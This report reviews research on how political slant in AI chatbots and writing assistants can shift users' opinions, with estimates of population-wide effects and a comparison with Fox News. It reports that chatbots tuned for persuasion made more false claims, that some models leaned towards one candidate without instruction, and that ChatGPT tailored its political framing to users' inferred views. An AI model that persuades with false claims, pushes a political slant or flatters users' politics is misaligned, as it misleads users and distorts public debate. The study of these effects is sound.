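Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a scale from 1 to 5, even when they rejected its suggestions. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports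 that people of all political leanings moved towards the assistant's view, and that the suggestions changed views more than ready-made arguments did.

If rival writing tools share a slant, they could shift the views of left-wing and right-wing users in the same direction. But the researchers chose the slant and made it strong, so the experiments don't measure how much an ordinary writing tool would shift anyone's views.

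### Chatbots told to persuade

Chatbots explicitly instructed to change people's minds have the largest effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

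The average effect was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot optimised for persuasion in every way they tested would reach 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

Models from different developers were broadly similar in persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, Grok 3 by 9.1, and an older version of GPT-4o by 8.6. An update to one company's model could therefore change its persuasiveness more than switching to another company's model would. The number of factual claims a model makes seems to explain much of its persuasiveness, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. The most persuasive settings also produced more false claims. If factual claims account for most of the effect, a default answer that lists more facts for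 one side might persuade people even when the model has not been instructed to do so.

About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. At that rate, a 9-point shift would shrink to between 3 and 4 points.

Chatbots have smaller effects on the choice between two famous candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. About a third of this increase remained after a month.

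The effect was stronger on the candidate's opponents than on supporters. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Science in Poland. The researchers found larger shifts in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, averaging about ten points according to Brewminate. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. People probably have less fixed opinions on such a proposal than on Trump.

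These figures are best seen as an upper range for the effect of a chatbot's default slant. According to Nature Asia, Lin and colleagues' participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. This may have put them on their guard, but the chatbot also spent the whole conversation trying to persuade them. The upper range may also be rising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

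Compared with the American result, Potter and colleagues' finding looks high for chatbots with no instructions to persuade. Their chatbots moved voters by 1.5 to 2.3 points, almost as much as chatbots that were instructed to persuade. The models may in effect have campaigned for Biden once the researchers made the candidates the subject. An estimate based on that study should therefore apply only to conversations about candidates.

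Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people resist a chatbot that argues for the other side. In Lin and colleagues' study, people who opposed the chatbot's side moved more than those who supported it, perhaps because supporters had less room to move. But in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, people moved 6.1 points less when the model argued against their party. The researchers had expected no difference, and a pilot had suggested the opposite, so they want to see the result repeated. Such resistance would affect the gap between the parties. If chatbots lean left and Republicans resist more than Democrats, average opinion moves left and the gap widens. If Republicans move more than Democrats, the gap narrows.

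### Does a warning help?

People who distrust a chatbot might be harder to influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds over three rounds of messages. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. A control group saw no warning.

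Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest warning, which removed 28% of the effect. The milder warning removed 23%. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. The reduction was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant.

The warnings in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments did not work, whether people saw them before or after writing. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that this was a surprise, because similar warnings do protect people against misinformation. Noticing the slant did not seem to help Fisher and colleagues' participants either. Just over half of those given a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and it influenced them about as much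 as it influenced those who did not. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias.

One possible explanation is that DiGiuseppe and Robison told people the chatbot was biased against their own party, which gave them a reason to argue with it. It is harder to argue with suggested words in a text box. In their experiment too, telling people more vaguely that AI models have biases which companies try to correct weakened persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did.

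Distrust of this strength would matter less across a whole population. If half of all users are Republicans who regard chatbots as hostile, and their distrust weakens the chatbots' effect on them by 28% while the effect on everyone else is unchanged, the average effect falls by 14%.

### Answers fitted to the user

Chatbots that remember their users may not give everyone the same default answers. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up ChatGPT accounts for two invented Americans, one with typical Republican views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and the other with typical Democratic views. Neither profile named a party. The researchers entered these views either in the settings, as standing information about the user, or in conversations that ChatGPT stored in its memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in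 new chats.

ChatGPT's answers varied with the politics it could infer from the user's account. More of its answers to the Republican account mentioned "economy" and "local", while more of its answers to the Democratic account mentioned "democracy" and "global". Answers to an account with no stated views were closest in wording to one of the Democratic sets, so ChatGPT's default seems to be nearer the Democratic side even before it adapts to a user.

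This small study examined one model's wording and had no human participants. ChatGPT saved nothing after the researchers had repeated the views ten times, and it saved the Democratic account's view on abortion only after a longer discussion. So a user who seldom mentions politics may get answers close to the default.

Adapting answers to each user's politics makes a chatbot's influence vary more between users, but can leave the average slant unchanged. If the default is −2 on the left-right scale, and a chatbot gives Democrats answers at −3 and Republicans answers at −1, the average for equal numbers of each is still −2. The chatbot would push the two groups in opposite directions only if its answers to Republicans were right of centre. In Potter and colleagues' conversations, the models favoured Biden with both Biden and Trump supporters, though more strongly with Biden supporters.

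Tailoring its arguments more closely to each person might also make a chatbot more persuasive, but the gain appears small. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person they were trying to persuade, and this increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average.

### Choosing a congenial chatbot

Users can also choose chatbots by their political slant, as newspaper readers do with papers. Those choices can push users in opposite directions only if there are chatbots on both sides of the users' own opinions and users notice the difference.

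Letting people choose among the three models, which all favoured Biden, would have hurt Trump more than assigning the models did. Potter and colleagues recombined their data to simulate Trump supporters using GPT-4, the least pro-Biden model, and everyone else using Llama 3, the most pro-Biden one. Biden's margin rose from −0.4 to 6.8 percentage points, a larger swing than in the full sample. Trump supporters were more receptive to a mildly pro-Biden model, while undecided voters were more receptive to a strongly pro-Biden one. This calculation used smaller groups, and nobody in the experiment chose their own model. People who pick their own chatbot may trust it more than one assigned by a researcher.

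### A voter guide without a common direction

A chatbot can change votes without pushing everyone the same way. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes how a team built an AI voter guide for the 2024 elections using information from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections. The team tested the guide on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The comparison group looked up the election in whatever source they preferred.

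People who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own policy views than the comparison group did. They also reported less hostility towards the other party and a stronger intention to vote. Because the match was judged against each user's own opinions, the guide could move conservatives to the right and progressives to the left if they had picked a candidate who didn't fit their views.

Such a tool can still change the result of an election. If more of one party's voters than the other's had been choosing candidates they disagreed with, correcting those choices would help the other party. A shift in vote share after people start using chatbots is therefore weak evidence of a slant, unless the users' policy views have shifted too.

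The guide differed from an ordinary chatbot in its sources and purpose, so the trial shows what a carefully built tool can do. The Stanford team plans to compare a similar assistant, VoteMate, with leading general models on accuracy and neutrality.

### Months of use, and everyone else

Most chatbot users have repeated conversations, but these experiments mainly measure the effect of a single session. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that repeated use might renew a small effect before it fades, or let it build up. The one-month follow-ups cannot show which would happen. Suppose someone has one political conversation a month, each moves them one point in the same direction, and a third of the effect is left after a month. If the remainder keeps shrinking by two-thirds every month, the total never exceeds 1.5 points, but if the remaining third is permanent, the total reaches almost 4.7 points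 after the twelfth conversation.

Later conversations may also have less effect than the first, since the user has already heard the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long, fact-filled discussions were the most persuasive, but that people may not want to have them outside a paid survey.

Participants also met the chatbot's arguments largely on their own, without the friends, newspapers and campaigns that could weaken or reinforce the effect in daily life. Researchers who randomly assign individuals can't observe how talking with friends changes the effect, because most of a participant's friends are outside the experiment. To find out, they would have to give different chatbots to whole groups of friends or whole towns, then measure the average opinion and the spread of opinions in each group after several months.

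## How many people are reached and how large the total shift could be

About three weeks before the 2026 American midterm elections, 8% of US adults were using chatbots to find information about them. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports this figure from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people conducted between 12 and 18 October.

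According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of these users looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. That last group is only about 3% of all adults. Use was higher among people under 50 (11%) than among older people (4%), who vote more often, so probably a little under 8% of actual voters used chatbots for election information.

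Chatbot fact-checking may matter more than its small audience suggests. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, compares chatbots in this role to a referee who decides which other sources are right. A slanted chatbot could therefore weaken the influence of sources that might otherwise offset its slant.

### Why estimates of reach differ

Surveys that ask broader questions get much higher figures. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% of American registered voters in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of adults never use chatbots for information about politics, which leaves up to 44% who sometimes do.

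Figures from other countries fall in the same range. The think tank Demos found that one in five British adults, more than 10 million people, used a chatbot or AI search for information about elections in 2026, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*. Lee, citing the Digital News Report 2026, reports that 14% of South Koreans get news from chatbots every week, double the share a year earlier and above the world average of 10%. Neither figure is directly comparable with Pew's 8%, because the British one includes AI search and the Korean one covers all news.

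Survey questions about elections miss many of the political answers people get from chatbots. An employee may ask for a summary of the arguments about the minimum wage, a patient whether governments should require vaccination, and a student what caused a civil war. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a survey by the health research group KFF in which 29% of Americans used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. A slant in any of these answers could affect people who would tell a pollster they had never asked a chatbot about politics.

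Total use, by contrast, overstates how many people get political answers from chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report based on a February survey, that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 24% do so daily. But people also use them for entertainment, pictures and diet advice, and only 13% of adults get news from them. The report also found that 60% read the AI summaries above search results. These readers may see a political answer without choosing to consult an AI, though most searches aren't about politics either.

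The share of American adults who sometimes get a politically relevant answer is therefore probably between 8% and 60%. No survey has measured it directly, and people may not recognise such answers.

### Market shares

A developer's influence on the average depends on how much people use its models. The table's worldwide figures are estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported in 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). The American figures come from the Pew Research Center's February survey. They add up to more than the total share of users because many people use several chatbots.

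| Chatbot | Share of the world market, end of May 2026 | US adults who use it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | 44% |
| Gemini | 27.7% | 24% |
| Claude | 10.3% | 6% |
| Copilot | under 5% | 17% |
| Meta AI | under 5% | 14% |
| Grok | under 5% | 8% |

Copilot is not a fully separate source, since Microsoft has built it largely on OpenAI's models.

ChatGPT's lead is much larger when analysts count visits instead of people. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts its share of web and app sessions across six chatbots at more than 81% in September. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month counts as one monthly user for each, but ChatGPT gets nearly all of that person's sessions. Sessions are therefore the better guide to exposure, although neither measure shows which chatbots people ask about politics. With one company at 81%, the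 market would have at most about 1.5 effective voices, even if the models' deviations were uncorrelated.

### An estimate in three cases

These figures allow a rough estimate of how far chatbots could move a whole population:

population shift = reach × (effect per unit of slant × average slant − influence of the replaced source)

Reach is the share of the population that gets politically relevant answers. Slant is the share of a chatbot's answers that lean left minus the share that lean right, so a chatbot whose answers all leaned left would score 1. The average slant weights each developer by its share of use. The effect per unit of slant is how far a chatbot with a slant of 1 would move its users. The last term accounts for what those users would have read or watched otherwise.

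A reasonable input for slant is 0.2 to the left, within the range of 0.07 to 0.24 that Aldahoul and colleagues found on real users' questions. For the effect, we can use 3 points, the top of the range that Lin and colleagues found for chatbots told to campaign for Harris or Trump. The estimate assumes that each point on Lin and colleagues' 100-point scale of support equals one voter in a hundred changing sides, that a fifth of the slant has a fifth of the effect, and that the sources that chatbots replaced had no slant on balance.

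**All developers share the slant.** Among the people reached, support for the left rises by 3 × 0.2, or 0.6 points. If 8% of the population is reached, support across the whole population rises by 0.05 points. If the 49% of adults who use chatbots were all affected equally, the rise would be 0.29 points.

**One small developer leans the other way.** Grok accounts for about 7% of all uses of the chatbots on Pew's list. If a developer of that size leans right by 0.2 while the others lean left by 0.2, the average leftward slant is 0.93 × 0.2 − 0.07 × 0.2, or 0.172, and the shift shrinks by only 14%. Even if its model took the right's side in every answer, the average would still be 0.116 to the left. A completely one-sided chatbot would need a sixth of the market to cancel a slant of 0.2 in all its rivals.

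If two developers' chatbots are equally used, and one leans left by 0.2 while the other leans right by 0.2, the average slant is zero and so is the population's shift. Their users still move 0.6 points in opposite directions, which would widen the gap between the parties if people chose chatbots that agreed with them.

| Case | Average slant to the left | Shift at 8% reach | Shift at 49% reach |
|---|---|---|---|
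| All developers share the slant | 0.20 | 0.05 points | 0.29 points |
| A developer with 7% of use leans right | 0.17 | 0.04 points | 0.25 points |
| Two equal developers oppose each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shifts this small could decide only very close elections. A voter who switches from one main party to the other changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of 0.05 points changes the margin by 0.1 points, and a shift of 0.29 points by about 0.6. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, a margin of 0.01 points. Donald Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points in 2016, and Joe Biden won Georgia by about the same margin in 2020. The larger shift could have reversed any of these results, but not Trump's lead of 1.5 points in the national vote in 2024.

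### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the case where all developers share the slant and reach is 8%.

| Input | Low value | High value | Resulting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 3% | 49% | 0.02 to 0.29 points |
| Effect of a completely one-sided chatbot | 1 point | 10.6 points | 0.02 to 0.17 points |
| Average slant | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.06 points |

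The low effect is the part of a 3-point shift that remains after a month, and the high effect is the shift Aldahoul and colleagues found when chatbots argued about policies instead of candidates.

Reach has the widest range in the table, but the plausible size of the effect depends on which reach figure is used. The 3% are people who asked for help with their vote, and the experiments on candidates apply to them fairly well. Most of the 49% never have such a conversation, and a slanted phrase in an answer about vaccines probably moves them much less than a chatbot campaigning for Harris would. Combining the highest reach, effect and slant gives a shift of 1.2 points, but only if nearly half the population has what amounts to a long political argument with a chatbot.

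The effect of ordinary answers is therefore the most important unknown. In the larger of the two experiments with natural conversations, Aldahoul and colleagues could not distinguish this effect from zero. If it is zero, ordinary answers will produce no total shift, however many people they reach and however strong the shared slant.

The size and direction of the shift could both depend on which source the chatbot replaces. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a tax plan instead of reading an equally persuasive newspaper that leans equally far left gets no additional push. If the replaced source leaned right by 0.3, the person would lose a push to the right and gain one to the left, and the shift in the first case would grow from 0.05 to 0.12 points. If the replaced source leaned left by 0.4, the person would move to the right, even though the chatbot leans left.

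Chatbots seem to replace other sources more for some tasks than for others. Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that people clicked through to other websites less often when an AI summary appeared in search results, so the summaries replace some reading. For breaking news, chatbots have replaced little so far. In a separate Pew poll, reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, only 1% of Americans turned to a chatbot first, compared with 36% who went to their preferred news organisation and 28% who used a search engine.

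### What Fox News did to votes

Economists have measured how a slanted news source affected real elections, and the estimate can be compared with their results. The conservative cable channel Fox News started in October 1996. In *The Fox News Effect*, Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared American towns where cable carried the channel by the 2000 election with towns where it did not.

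DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns within the same county or congressional district that had similar populations and cable systems, because cable companies might have added Fox News first where voters were already turning Republican. Among such towns, getting the channel early seemed to be largely a matter of chance. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the vote had risen since 1996 by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News was available.

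To express this as an effect on viewers, economists use the persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour among those who received the message and would not have behaved that way anyway:

persuasion rate = change in vote share/(extra share of people exposed × share not already voting that way)

Suppose a channel gains 10% of a town's residents as viewers, half of whom already supported a party, and raises that party's share of the vote by 0.5 points. The persuasion rate is 0.005/(0.10 × 0.5), or 10%. For Fox News, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated a rate between 3% and 28%, a wide range because they had two very different measures of how many people watched.

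A chatbot told to campaign is in the lower part of that range. If everyone in an experiment talks to it and support for its candidate rises from 50% to 53%, the rate is 0.03/0.5, or 6%. A default chatbot with a fifth of the slant would have a rate of about 1.2%.

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News moved the national vote in 2000 by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes, which was enough to affect the result in Florida. That shift is between the two estimates for chatbots that all share a slant.

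*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used a different feature of the cable system, Fox News's channel number. People who flip through channels watch the low-numbered ones more, and local cable companies had given Fox News its number for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Where the number led people to watch Fox News for 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 percentage points higher.

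Martin and Yurukoglu also modeled how people choose channels and how their views then change. They estimated that without Fox News, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because more people watched and the channel moved further right. These estimates depend more on the model's assumptions than the comparison of channel numbers does, but they are a reason not to treat an early estimate for chatbots as a forecast.

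Chatbots could have a smaller effect than Fox News because they mostly answer what users ask, whereas Fox News chose its own topics and covered politics for hours a day. Fox News also had a much stronger slant than the average default of a leading chatbot. But chatbots could have a larger effect because many people consult them for help with something else and may not expect politics in the answer, whereas viewers could tell that Fox News was conservative and avoid it. Chatbots can also respond to a user's objections.

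Fox News competed with channels to its left, and viewers could switch to them. Switching between chatbots gives users less protection to the extent that rival chatbots share a slant. But a shared slant is also more likely to resemble that of the sources chatbots replace, since the models were trained on many of them.

### Do Republicans and Democrats use different chatbots?

So far, there is little sign that ordinary users choose their chatbots by party. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

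Republicans and Democrats also seem to prefer the same chatbots. In a survey in EMI Research Solutions' *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and the chatbots ranked in the same order in every political group. EMI, a market research firm, surveyed people who evidently use AI more than the general public does, so the similarity between the parties is more informative than the exact shares.

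*The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for education, and it reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries. Employers may decide which model their staff can use, in which case workers couldn't pick one that suits their politics.

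Political professionals appear to choose chatbots along party lines. Anchor Change's survey of campaign staff, *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, found that Democrats favoured Claude, Republicans favoured ChatGPT, and Grok's users were almost all Republicans. Campaign staff pay far more attention to politics than most people, so their choices may show where the public is heading or may just reflect their profession.

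Even among people who all use ChatGPT, its memory of past conversations makes the answers they get differ slightly. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races asked ChatGPT the same political questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. They asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation between answers. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers used memory, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

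With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Individual answers could change much more. One Republican in Ohio who asked whom to vote for got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. One Democrat in Michigan got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it.

Those results are preliminary, but an average change this small would leave most of a shared default in place.

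### Looking for a shift in the population

No one appears to have linked a change in a population's political opinions to chatbot use. Elections held so far offer little evidence either way. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines predictions that generative AI would disrupt the elections of 2023 and 2024. Nearly half the world's population could vote in those years, but only 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2024, about half the share in 2026.

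Trends in opinion are hard to interpret without a comparison group. In Pew's surveys, Americans' support for the death penalty rose from 60% in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to 66% in July 2026, even though several leading chatbots argue against it. Chatbots could still have had an effect, because crime, court cases and party politics also changed over those five years, and support might have risen further without chatbots.

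Comparing users with non-users over time would help measure the shift, but ordinary surveys are too small. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two national surveys, of 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with results by party and AI use. If half of each sample used chatbots and the two samples contained different people, users' and non-users' trends would have to differ by about 11 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The estimate above puts the shift among users at 0.6 points. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would make the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to detect a shift that small.

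It is also hard to measure the shift by comparing chatbot users with non-users. People who start using chatbots tend to be younger and better off, and their opinions might have changed anyway. Comparing ChatGPT users with Gemini users would avoid some of this problem, but it would miss the effect of any slant the two models share. Non-users are also affected to some degree, since they talk to people who use chatbots.

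Researchers would therefore need something like the cable companies' arbitrary choices. Chatbots became available almost everywhere in a country at once, so researchers can't compare towns that got them early with towns that got them late. There may be substitutes, such as a phone maker installing an assistant on only some of its phones, a temporary ban, or an update that suddenly changes one chatbot's slant. A study would also need records of what people asked and what answers they got, because self-reported use is a poor measure of political exposure.

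Full election results could solve the sampling problem, as they did for DellaVigna and Kaplan, but the effect might still be too small to detect. If chatbot use were 10 percentage points higher in some counties for reasons unrelated to politics, and users moved by 0.6 points, the vote in those counties would differ by 0.06 points, about a tenth of the Fox News effect.
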